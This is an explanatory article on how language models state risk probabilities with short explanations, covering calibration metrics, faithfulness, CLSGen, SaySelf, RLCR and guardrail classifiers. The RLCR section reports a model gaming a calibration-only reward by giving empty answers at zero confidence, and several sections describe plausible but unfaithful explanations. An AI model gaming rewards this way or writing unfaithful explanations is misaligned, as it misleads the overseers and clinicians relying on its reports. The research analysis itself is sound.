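# Short explanations of language models' risk estimates, and how reliable they are

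## What a risk estimate is, and what its explanation should do

A risk estimate is a probability, or a score that can be read as one, that a stated bad outcome will occur, such as a patient dying or a borrower defaulting. It can also be the probability that a request to a chatbot is harmful. Statisticians have long computed such estimates from tables of measurements. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce them from ordinary prose and add a short explanation, one to a few sentences of plain language giving the reasons for the estimate. A self-explanation is an explanation written by the same model that made the estimate.

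In an invented example, an 81-year-old woman with heart failure leaves hospital after pneumonia. Her breathing is steady again, and she goes to a nursing home instead of her own flat. A language model reads her discharge note, the summary that a doctor writes when a patient leaves, and puts her risk of death within 30 days at 0.12. It adds one sentence: "Her heart failure is advanced, but the pneumonia has cleared and her breathing is stable." *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost 50,000 discharge notes to train and test a model that predicts death within 30 days.

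### Ranking and calibration

The woman will either die within the month or survive it, and neither event would show that 0.12 was wrong. Patients with identical notes can fare differently. A test therefore needs many patients, and Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, give the usual standard. A model is calibrated if, for every score r that it hands out, the outcome occurs in a share r of the cases with that score:

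$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{score} = r) = r$$

Here Y = 1 means death. If the scores are well calibrated, about 12 in 100 patients with a score of 0.12 will die. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort the estimates into bins (usually ten), take the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the observed death rate, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more patients. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect.

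Ranking patients by risk is a different skill, commonly measured by the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it even if its risk estimates are far too high or too low.

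Suppose that 100 patients leave a hospital, 80 in fair health and 20 frail. Within 30 days, 12 of them die, 2 from the first group and 10 from the second. Three imaginary models score the patients.

| Model | Score for the 80 in fair health | Score for the 20 frail patients | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well scaled | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Badly scaled | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
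| Constant | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |

There are 12 × 88 = 1,056 ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived. The well-scaled and badly scaled models both give the patient who died the higher risk in 780 pairs, the same risk in 256 and the lower risk in 20. Counting each tie as half, both have an AUC of 0.86. Yet the badly scaled model's average estimate is 0.36, three times the true rate. If a ward called in a specialist for every patient with a risk above 0.20, it would do so for 20 patients using the well-scaled model and for all 100 using the badly scaled one. The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help staff choose whom to visit because it gives every patient the same estimate.

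Bad scaling is easier to fix than a failure to tell patients apart. A hospital with a record of outcomes can replace 0.25 with 0.025 and 0.80 with 0.50 without changing how patients are ranked. Rescaling can't help the constant model tell patients apart, because it gives them all the same estimate.

### Four ways to get the number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. We can use these probabilities to calculate a risk estimate. For example, if the prompt ends in a multiple-choice question, with A for death within 30 days and B for survival, the estimated risk of death is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). Cruz and colleagues used this method with 17 models and US census records. Their main task was to predict from ten facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000. A high income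 isn't a bad outcome, but predicting it has the same form as estimating a risk, since people who share all ten facts can still differ in income.

Most of the models ranked people better than a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, that the researchers had fitted to 1.5 million records. But the models' probabilities were badly off. Models trained only on raw text gave scores bunched around 0.5. Models trained further to follow instructions, the kind that people chat with, often gave scores near 0 or 1, whether or not the facts justified such certainty. Yoon and colleagues mention another weakness, that the score is sensitive to how the model splits its answer into tokens.

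The simplest alternative is to ask for a number and use what the model writes. In the census experiment, this cut the ECE of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 0.24 to 0.05, but slightly worsened its ranking (its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.83). Calibration also improved for most of the other instruction-trained models. This result does not hold everywhere. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how the way of asking affects the probabilities models give, notes that models' stated confidence is often too high.

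Stated numbers are also coarse. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) asked two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, to estimate the risk of death in hospital for 3,228 intensive-care patients. Seven values made up 75% of the estimates from gpt-oss-120b and 87% of those from Qwen3-14B, and the estimates cannot rank two patients who share a value. For the same patients, gpt-oss-120b produced 55 different stated numbers but 1,375 different answer-token probabilities.

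One can also ask the model the same yes-or-no question many times, with some randomness in its responses, and count the answers. If 12 of 100 answers are "death", the estimate is 0.12. Ten runs can give only multiples of 0.1, so they can't produce 0.12, and with 30 runs chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 0.06 either way. Even with many runs, a model that put the woman's risk at 12% but always answered with the more likely outcome would answer "survival" every time, giving an estimate of 0. The count measures how much the model's answers vary, which may differ from how much outcomes vary among similar patients.

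Jang and colleagues found that the count ranked the intensive-care patients better than a single stated number only at around 30 samples, with a matching rise in computation. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), in which models exchange probabilities for their possible next actions, reports that sampling beat stated numbers for GPT-4.1-mini and performed about the same for GPT-5.4-nano. Correcting the stated numbers afterwards did about as well as sampling for GPT-4.1-mini and better for GPT-5.4-nano.

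A hospital that knows which of its past patients died can instead train a classification layer, a small addition to the language model. The model turns the note into a long list of numbers, and the layer turns that list into one probability. Training adjusts the layer, and often the model beneath it, on cases with known outcomes. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. For death within 30 days, the ordinary procedure gave an AUROC of 0.88 and a Brier score of 0.064. They then added terms to the training that penalise confident errors and pull each estimate towards the death rate among similar patients. The Brier score fell to 0.038, while the AUROC rose only to 0.89, so ordinary fine-tuning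 had ranked the patients almost as well, but its probabilities matched actual death rates less well. Both versions gave the rare deaths extra weight in training, a common practice that tends to push estimates up, so some of the error may come from that weighting rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The layer needs labelled cases and produces no text. Yoon and colleagues found that training a model only for classification can destroy its ability to write.

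Later work has covered more kinds of data, and its results don't contradict those from the census data. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) covered 316 tasks in 31 datasets from fields such as finance, medicine and transport. The median ECE, using answer-token probabilities, was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Often a model's estimates for a task were nearly all too high or nearly all too low, like those of the badly scaled model in the table. AUROCs also varied widely between questions about the same data, from below 0.5 to above 0.9. Good results on predicting deaths are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict, for example, readmissions.

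Newer models do better on some tasks. Jang and colleagues had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reason before stating its estimates. It reached an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.085 for death in hospital, and 0.72 and 0.161 for the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. Only 4% of the patients in the sepsis dataset developed it, so the ECE, which measures the average gap between estimated and observed rates, was about four times the sepsis rate.

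*Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that the numbers models state can be reliable. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 estimated what share of a set of cybersecurity tasks an AI agent would solve, with calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But the models were shown other agents' results, and they were estimating a success rate over many tasks. A forecast of what will happen to one woman next month has neither advantage. If nobody has checked the model's estimates against outcomes, her 0.12 can at best help decide her place in the queue.

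### What "reliable" can mean

If a check shows that 12 in 100 patients with the woman's score die, the estimate is right in the only sense it can be. We still need to judge whether the explanation agrees with the estimate, is informative, and is faithful.

The sentence about her heart failure agrees with the estimate of 0.12, because one grave condition and two reassuring signs fit a risk well above zero and far below even odds. It is also informative, because a reader who had only the number would not know about the heart failure or the recovery from pneumonia. But if an engineer deletes every mention of heart failure from the note, the model still returns 0.12. If the engineer changes "discharged to nursing home" to "discharged home", it returns 0.05. The sentence is unfaithful because it does not mention the nursing home, which moved the model's output.

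This could mislead her doctor. The doctor may know that she is going to the nursing home for only two weeks, because the daughter who looks after her is abroad. If the sentence had named the nursing home, the doctor would have known to discount the estimate. Instead, it mentions her heart failure, so the doctor checks that, finds it just as described, and trusts the estimate more than is warranted.

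The explanation's plausibility persuaded the doctor. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and assumes those reasons are the model's own. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

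Asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because people do not know how the model reached its output. Their ratings can only measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with experts' reasons does not test faithfulness either, since a model may reach the expert's answer in a different way, or reach a wrong answer for reasons no expert would give.

Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, it may not reflect how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether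 an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

Asking the model how sure it is of its reasons does not help either. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models on arithmetic and common-sense questions. The models' stated confidence was nearly always high and was not a reliable guide. Those models are now old and the tasks were not risk estimates, but the result is reason enough to test a model's stated confidence before relying on it.

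Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a method's faithfulness should be judged by degree, for particular tasks and inputs, rather than as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies what the model did, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. For the invented patient, the questions are how much of the 0.12 estimate the sentence accounts for, and whether the same model's explanations are more faithful for other notes.

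### Reasons before the number, or after it

The edits to the discharge note show whether the sentence describes what drove the estimate, but not whether the sentence helped produce it. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Correlational Counterfactual Test of explanations, distinguishes explanatory from causal faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text reflects how the model came to its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the decision depended on the text.

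Only text that comes before the estimate can meet that demand. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the tokens before it. If the model writes "0.12" first, the reason that follows cannot affect the number. That reason can still describe the causes of the estimate correctly, so explanatory faithfulness remains possible. If the reason comes first, it is part of the input from which the model produces the number, and changing "advanced" to "mild" may change the estimate.

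Reasoning written before a risk estimate may also have no effect on it. Siegel and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which reasoning written before the answer was still unfaithful. A capable model can answer some questions from the input alone, regardless of the reasoning it writes first. They add that the reasoning could mislead readers even when the model's number depends on it, because the model might come to use words differently from people.

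Putting the reasons first can also distort the estimate. Jang and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-120b answered directly, the probability of its preferred answer ranged widely between 0.5 and 1. When it reasoned first, that probability was at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients, so a risk like 0.12 would have come out as practically 0 or 1. In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with a conclusion, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer token then did little more than repeat it.

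The reasoning also tended to be one-sided. Jang and colleagues show two of ten responses the model gave for one patient from another set of records. One cites only signs of decline and predicts death, while the other cites only signs of recovery and predicts survival. Each answer may well have depended on the reasoning before it, but a doctor who saw only one response would not know how mixed the evidence was. Adding the instruction "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide" helped a little. When the risk was taken as the share of ten answers that predicted death, the instruction lowered the ECE of gpt-oss-120b from 0.236 to 0.205 and left the AUROC almost unchanged.

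## Training one model to give a probability and a short reason

A model that reads a discharge note and returns a probability, such as 0.12, with a short reason, such as a sentence about heart failure, can write the reason first or give the probability first. It can also produce the two separately from the same internal state, which is the set of numbers it has computed from the note. This choice determines which output, if either, can influence the other, and therefore what a reader can conclude when the two agree. Developers of guardrail models, which judge whether a request or an answer is safe, face the same choice.

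### The order of the two outputs

Let x be the note, e the explanation, r the risk estimate and h the internal state. The sign ~ means the model samples its text, so a second run may give different words.

$$\text{Reason first:}\quad e \sim P(e \mid x), \qquad r = f(x, e)$$

$$\text{Estimate first:}\quad r = f(x), \qquad e \sim P(e \mid x, r)$$

$$\text{Shared state:}\quad h = g(x), \qquad r = f(h), \qquad e \sim P(e \mid h)$$

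When the model writes the reason before the estimate, the reason can change the estimate, but it might not. The estimate then also varies by chance between runs, because the model may focus on the nursing home in one run and the pneumonia in another.

When the model gives its estimate first, a badly worded reason can't change the estimate, but the model then writes the reason to fit a number it has already produced. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, warn that models tend to make up their explanations in this setting. One could test for this by replacing an estimate of, say, 0.12 with 0.80 before the model writes its reason. If the model then finds grounds for 0.80 in the same note, the agreement between its reason and the original number is little evidence that the reason explains the estimate.

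When a model produces the estimate and the sentence from a shared state, neither can copy the other, so agreement between them has to come from the note. Agreement is therefore better evidence than when the estimate comes first, but it doesn't show that both outputs used the same facts. The state consists of thousands of numbers, and the estimate may depend on those that encode the nursing home while the sentence depends on those that encode heart failure.

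Cahlik and colleagues tried a version of the shared state on tasks where they knew the right reasons. Their model first writes a compact code that records its intermediate decisions. They then run the model twice from that point, once with the command "ANSWER" and once with "EXPLAIN". One task imitates a mortgage review in which a fixed series of comparisons decides whether the applicant gets the loan. For one applicant, the code was "1,0,0,0,1", the answer approved the mortgage, and the explanation listed the four comparisons (on loan-to-value ratio, income, age and debt) that led to the approval.

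In another task, the models had to classify lists of eight numbers by a weighted sum. Without the code, the answers and explanations of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, gave the same class in 63% of test cases. With the code, they agreed in 96.5%, and the researchers could not parse the outputs in the other 3.5%. The accuracy of the answers rose from 64% to 89%, but the accuracy of the explanations fell from 99% to 87.5%. The models often copied the code into both the answer and the explanation, so a mistake in the code now appeared in both. This is an improvement for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should contain the mistake.

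The model has access to the original question throughout, so it could in principle produce either output without using the code. The tasks also had known rules, from which the researchers could write perfect explanations for training, whereas no hospital has such a rule for predicting deaths.

### How CLSGen trains both outputs

In their work on discharge notes, Yoon and colleagues first trained a language model only to classify, without any explanations in the training data. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they asked it for text in a fixed format. After the 11th epoch, it produced almost nothing usable, and after the 13th, its outputs consisted of fragments such as "Pom Pom Pom" and pieces of other languages. Agreement between the classifications in the text and those of the classifier fell from the start of training, while the model could still write, so checking only for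 fluency would have missed the early decline.

CLSGen trains the model to classify and to write at the same time, so it needs an explanation for each training note. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, writes these explanations. The researchers picked it for its reasoning ability. It reads a note without seeing the patient's outcome, then writes an explanation and a verdict of death or survival. A program compares the verdict with the patient's record and stores the explanation if the two match and the format is right. Otherwise, the second model tries again, up to five times in all. If every attempt fails, the program drops the note from the training data.

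Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is trained on these explanations. Its prompt contains the instructions, the note and a question, and ends with the word "Reasoning:". At the last token of the prompt, the model computes a list of numbers that it normally uses to choose the next word. CLSGen also feeds this list to a classification layer, called the head, which returns the probability of death. The model then writes its explanation, followed by a line such as "Classification: 1:death".

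Training minimises the sum of two losses, with equal weight on each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The text loss, L_gen, is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token of the stored explanation and label. The classification loss, L_cls, is the negative logarithm of the probability the head gave to the actual outcome. If the head puts a woman's risk of death at 0.12 and she lives, the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If she dies, it is −ln 0.12, or 2.12. Both losses adjust the same small set of weights added to the model, so the text loss preserves the model's ability to write while the classification loss trains its risk estimate.

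This is a loose shared-state design. The head's probability and the first word of the explanation depend on the same list of numbers. The model can use the whole note again to generate each later word, but not to compute the probability.

The only limit on length is a 384-token cap on the output, enough for a long paragraph. Neither loss penalises length, so the model learns to write explanations about as long as the stored ones. A developer who wanted one-sentence explanations would have to ask the second model for them when building the training data.

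### What CLSGen achieved

Yoon and colleagues trained their model on 34,759 discharge notes to predict death within 30 and within 90 days, and tested it on 7,568. They also ran a test on CliniFact, a dataset in which the model judges whether a medical paper's abstract supports a claim about a clinical trial. The table gives the AUROC. The two columns for plain Llama show the model without fine-tuning, one using a stated probability and the other using ten sampled verdicts.

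| Task | Plain Llama, stated | Plain Llama, ten verdicts | Convolutional network | CLSGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.660 | 0.746 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.626 | 0.716 | 0.836 | 0.857 |
| CliniFact | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.853 | 0.946 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the predictions of death. But at 30 days, the convolutional network, an older and far smaller kind of text classifier, did just as well. CLSGen scored 0.8586 and the network scored 0.8582, a smaller difference than the 0.0015 by which the network's score typically varied between training runs. For the 30-day task, a hospital would therefore gain only the generated text from using the larger model. At 90 days, CLSGen had a real lead.

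CLSGen's probabilities were also of little use as a simple alarm. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flagged 14% of the patients who died within 30 days, and 56% of the patients it flagged died in that time. A ward could choose a lower cut-off, but to choose sensibly, staff would need to know how closely the probabilities match actual death rates, and the main results include neither an ECE nor a Brier score.

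### What the agreement scores measure

CLSGen gives a probability from the head and a written verdict at the end of its text, so one can check whether the two agree. In the 30-day test, when a random note with the written verdict "death" was compared with a random note with the verdict "alive", the head gave the first note the higher probability 98% of the time.

Yoon and colleagues also turned each probability into a verdict, using a cut-off of 0.5, and compared it with the written one. For this they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

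$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. CLSGen's kappa was about 0.61.

The two scores can differ so much because one depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the head gave 0.40 to every note with the written verdict "death" and 0.05 to all others, the order would be perfect, but kappa would be 0 because no probability would pass the cut-off.

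Suppose the head gives ten of 1,000 notes a probability above 0.5 and the text marks ten as "death", with six notes in common. The verdicts then match on 992 notes, but chance alone would give about 980 matches, so kappa is only 0.60. A doctor who read the verdict "death" would find a probability below 0.5 beside it four times out of ten. This example is close to CLSGen's situation, because its precision and recall imply that about 1% of its test notes passed the cut-off, if those notes have the 4% death rate of the development set (the notes set aside for tuning).

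The most impressive result is how often the explanation matches the written verdict. Another language model read each explanation without the verdict and inferred which verdict it supported. Its answer differed from the written verdict in 0.03% of the 30-day cases, or about two notes, and in 4.8% of the CliniFact cases. This agreement is expected because the trained model writes the verdict directly after the explanation, so the verdict can follow from it. The comparison does not involve the probability.

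Yoon and colleagues conclude that the explanation is closely aligned with the classification result, and they suggest that the head and the text share one internal representation. The written verdict does align with the result, but the evidence for a shared representation is weaker, because two unrelated models that both predict deaths well would also tend to agree. Comparing CLSGen's written verdicts with the convolutional network's probabilities would help test this. If the network's probabilities ranked the verdicts nearly as well as the head's did, the agreement would be little evidence of a shared representation. The researchers also chose which epoch of the model to keep partly by its agreement scores on the development set.

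None of this measures faithfulness. The head produces its probability before the model writes the explanation, which rules out causal faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness remains possible, but neither loss trains the model for it. The classification loss compares the probability with the death record, and the text loss compares the explanation with sentences that a different model wrote about its own verdicts. The head could learn to rely on the nursing home while the model learned to write about heart failure, and every agreement score would stay high.

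### Explanations chosen by the outcome

The filter that picks CLSGen's training explanations uses whether the patient died, which nobody knows on the day of discharge. The second model doesn't see this outcome, so it can't tailor an explanation to it, but selecting explanations this way still introduces hindsight.

Suppose 100 patients have notes much like the old woman's, 12 of them die, and the second model writes "death" in 12% of its attempts on such notes. For a patient who died, the chance that the model writes "death" in at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%. The filter therefore keeps about 6 of the 12 patients who died and almost all of the 88 who survived.

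The 6 remaining notes from patients who died each have an explanation for expecting death, perhaps based on the advanced heart failure. The other 88 have explanations for expecting survival, perhaps based on the steady breathing, even though the notes were alike. A good explanation for a probability of 0.12 would include both kinds of evidence and how they balance, but the filter does nothing to favour such explanations. It may keep a poor argument that happened to reach the right verdict, and it removes a sensible argument for survival if the patient then died.

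The filter can also distort the probability. If it leaves 6 deaths among 94 patients, the head would learn a risk of about 6% when the true risk is 12%. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern on the development set for the 30-day task, where the filter dropped 138 of 302 deaths but only 101 of 7,203 survivors, lowering the death rate from 4.0% to 2.3%. If the training set lost similar shares of deaths and survivors, the head's probabilities are probably too low, and an AUROC would not reveal this.

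The researchers suggest that dropping the notes without a stored explanation may help training. They imagine a patient who leaves hospital in very stable health and dies in a car crash on the way home. Nothing in the note could have predicted the death, and an explanation that claimed otherwise would add noise to the training. This is a good reason to leave such notes out when training the text, but not when training the probability, because unforeseeable deaths are part of the risk. The two training losses don't have to use the same notes, so one could train the probability head on every patient and the text only on the notes with a stored explanation.

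Another option is to keep the incorrect predictions and label them as incorrect. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a system for predicting type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. One model writes five predictions with explanations for each patient, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to classify each as correct or incorrect. In use, the system combines several predictions and gives more weight to those the verifier scores highly. This method keeps the patients whom CLSGen's filter would drop. Correctness still depends on the outcome, so a careful argument that a patient would stay healthy is labeled incorrect if she is one of the few similar patients who develop diabetes.

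### SaySelf: explaining doubt from repeated answers

In an earlier method, *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to answer a question, say why it was unsure and state its confidence, the probability that its answer was right. They derived the explanations from variation among the model's own answers. One can read this confidence as a risk estimate in which the bad outcome is a wrong answer.

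The researchers took 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, and had a model such as Mistral 7B answer each one 100 times. A program grouped similar responses and picked one from each group. GPT-4 compared the picked responses and wrote a first-person summary of why the model was uncertain. The target confidence was the share of the 100 responses grouped with the correct one, on a scale of ten. The program removed questions that the model never answered correctly.

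Let x be the question, a the answer with its reasoning, e the explanation and q the confidence. The model first learned to imitate these examples by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\log P(a \mid x) + \log P(e \mid a, x) + \log P(q \mid a, e, x)\right]$$

The explanation thus comes after the answer and before the confidence, which it can influence. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

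$$R = 1 - 2(c - q)^2$$

Neither the loss nor the reward has a term for length, so the explanations are roughly as long as GPT-4's summaries.

Xu and colleagues report a large drop in calibration error on HotpotQA, from 0.667 when they simply asked Mistral for its confidence to 0.356 with SaySelf. However, their "ECE" is the average gap between q and c for single answers, without bins, and this measure favours overconfidence. If answers are right 12% of the time, stating 0.12 for each is perfectly calibrated but gives an average gap of 0.21, while stating 0 for each gives a gap of only 0.12. The same problem affects the finding that training without explanations raised the error, slightly on HotpotQA (to 0.375) and a lot on HaluEval, a dataset about made-up facts (from 0.266 to 0.429). The researchers also report that SaySelf separated right from wrong answers better than the other methods,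 and this result doesn't depend on the flawed measure.

The researchers also tested the explanations by having GPT-4 compare each one with a fresh set of the model's responses and score from 1 to 10 how well it described the disagreement among them. SaySelf averaged 8.3 on HotpotQA, against 6.5 for the original model. They call this faithfulness. It tests whether the explanation correctly describes how the model's answers vary, but not which facts in the input affected the model's confidence. SaySelf did poorly on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, scoring 5.5 while one of the simpler methods scored 8.1. Such questions produce few distinct responses to compare, and whether a patient will die within 30 days is a question of the same form.

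### Rewarding calibrated confidence

SaySelf's reward has a loophole. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns the full reward of 1, the same as a right answer with a confidence of 1. Xu and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, but in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that was already accurate and rewarded only its calibration. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration became perfect.

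Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for being right:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, and the expected penalty is then p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

$$p - p(1 - p) = p^2$$

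The average score grows with p, the answer's chance of being right, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.81 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.01. Without the point for being right, both would score the same.

Like the Brier score, a logarithmic penalty rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the point for a right answer. If an answer has a 25% chance of being right and the model states that confidence, the expected reward is −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. In a small guessing game, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the Brier version guessed right in 34% of cases. On HotpotQA the logarithmic version did not fail this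 way, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

The main experiment used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with some or all of the necessary evidence missing. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. It was compared with the same model trained only to answer correctly. Accuracy was almost equal, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for ordinary training, but ECE was 0.03 for RLCR and 0.37 for ordinary training. On six other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 of ordinary training but still too large for anyone to rely on the stated confidence.

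The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the ordinarily trained model to add one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

To test whether the analysis held useful information, Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right from the text, with the stated confidence removed. Small classifiers did better when the text included the analysis, but classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well without it, apparently because they could judge the solution directly. The RLCR model is also that size, so it may base its confidence on the solution rather than on the analysis. Editing the analysis and checking whether the confidence changes would test this directly.

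On mathematics problems, the analyses were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps of the solution, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10, down from 0.26 with ordinary training. Using better analyses from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 in 500 training examples lowered the ECE only to 0.08. The reward depends only on the answer and the confidence, so it doesn't favor precise analyses over vague ones, which would require a reward for faithfulness.

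RLCR does not reward brevity either. The researchers capped whole responses at 1,536 tokens for HotpotQA and 4,096 for mathematics, and responses grew longer within those caps during training.

### From right answers to uncertain futures

In these experiments the answer already existed and a program could check it, whereas a risk estimate concerns something that hasn't happened yet. This makes training easier in one respect. A model that must give the probability of death within 30 days can't swap the question for one it is sure to get wrong, so it can't exploit the plain Brier score in this way.

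Training needs many similar cases because the reward from any single case is noisy. Suppose the woman's true risk of death is 0.12, and compare a model that estimates 0.12 with one that estimates 0. If she lives, the first has a penalty of 0.0144 and the second has none. If she dies, the penalties are 0.77 and 1. The estimate of 0.12 has the lower average penalty, but in 88 of 100 such cases the overconfident estimate of 0 earns a higher reward.

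Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, encountered this problem when they trained a model to give a team's chance of winning during an American football game. Rewarding the model based on the actual result failed. They attribute the failure to the noise in single results and to the effect of training on the reasoning before the forecast. Reinforcement learning of this kind adjusts the probability of every token in a response according to the response's reward, so a lucky result strengthens the reasoning that preceded it, even if that reasoning was poor.

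They replaced each game's result as the training target with the share of past teams in a similar state of play that went on to win, and they stopped the reward from changing the reasoning. One version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, gave its forecast without reasoning. It became as well calibrated as the betting market, though a simple statistical table reached the same Brier score. Another version reasoned first, but the reward adjusted only the forecast, which continued to follow from the reasoning. For patients, the equivalent target would be the death rate among people with similar notes, which Wang and colleagues also used in *CURA*. Two patients are less likely than two games to be in nearly the same state, so the target would be rougher in a hospital.

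Other results on outcome-based rewards are more encouraging. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training on 100,000 true-or-false questions about world events, most of them synthetic, with news articles as input. The average of seven runs reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger models of the time.

The closest evidence to the discharge notes comes from Jang and colleagues, whose system TRIAGE predicts clinical risks and writes a rationale for each. When trained only on example rationales, TRIAGE had a mean ECE of 0.180 across the medical benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then lowered the mean ECE to 0.038 and the mean Brier score from 0.138 to 0.077. Its mean AUROC of 0.873 was about equal to the 0.870 of the best specialised model, which produces no text.

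## Safety classifiers that state a risk and a reason

A guardrail model reads a user's request, a chatbot's answer, or an action that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) is about to take, often together with a written safety policy, and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Some guardrail models also give a category of harm, a probability and a short explanation. The probability is a risk estimate, but unlike a forecast of death, it usually can't be checked against a later outcome. It is checked against labels chosen by people or other models, so a calibrated guardrail model predicts how often labellers judge similar cases unsafe, which may differ from how often those cases lead to harm.

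Someone who reviews blocked requests needs to know what triggered the verdict. Suppose a student asks how not to bomb a test at school, and the guardrail model blocks the question. If the model's explanation cites the word "bomb", the reviewer can see the mistake immediately. If it gives a polished sentence about threats to schools instead, the reviewer may uphold the block.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, has proposed using such a probability to restrain AI agents. A separate model would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate passed a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If allowing a harmful action causes a loss of H and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of B, blocking leads to a smaller loss on average when the probability exceeds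 B / (B + H). With H at 99 times B, the threshold is 0.01. The estimates then have to be accurate near 0.01, so a model that states only round numbers such as 0.05 and 0.10 is of little use. The system can block an action without an explanation, but a person needs one to judge whether the block was right.

### The verdict first, the explanation on request

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents two guardrail models from Alibaba, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The first token the model generates stands for a category, such as drug crimes or hacker attacks, and the token's probability serves as the confidence. An operator sets a threshold for each category, and the system labels the text unsafe if the confidence reaches that threshold. The model can stop after the first token, which keeps the check fast, or go on to write an explanation for an auditor.

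Although the explanation comes after the category, the Alibaba researchers argue that training on both together guides the model towards categories that it can coherently justify. But the category in each training example is already set before the explanation starts, so the model is trained to justify a given answer.

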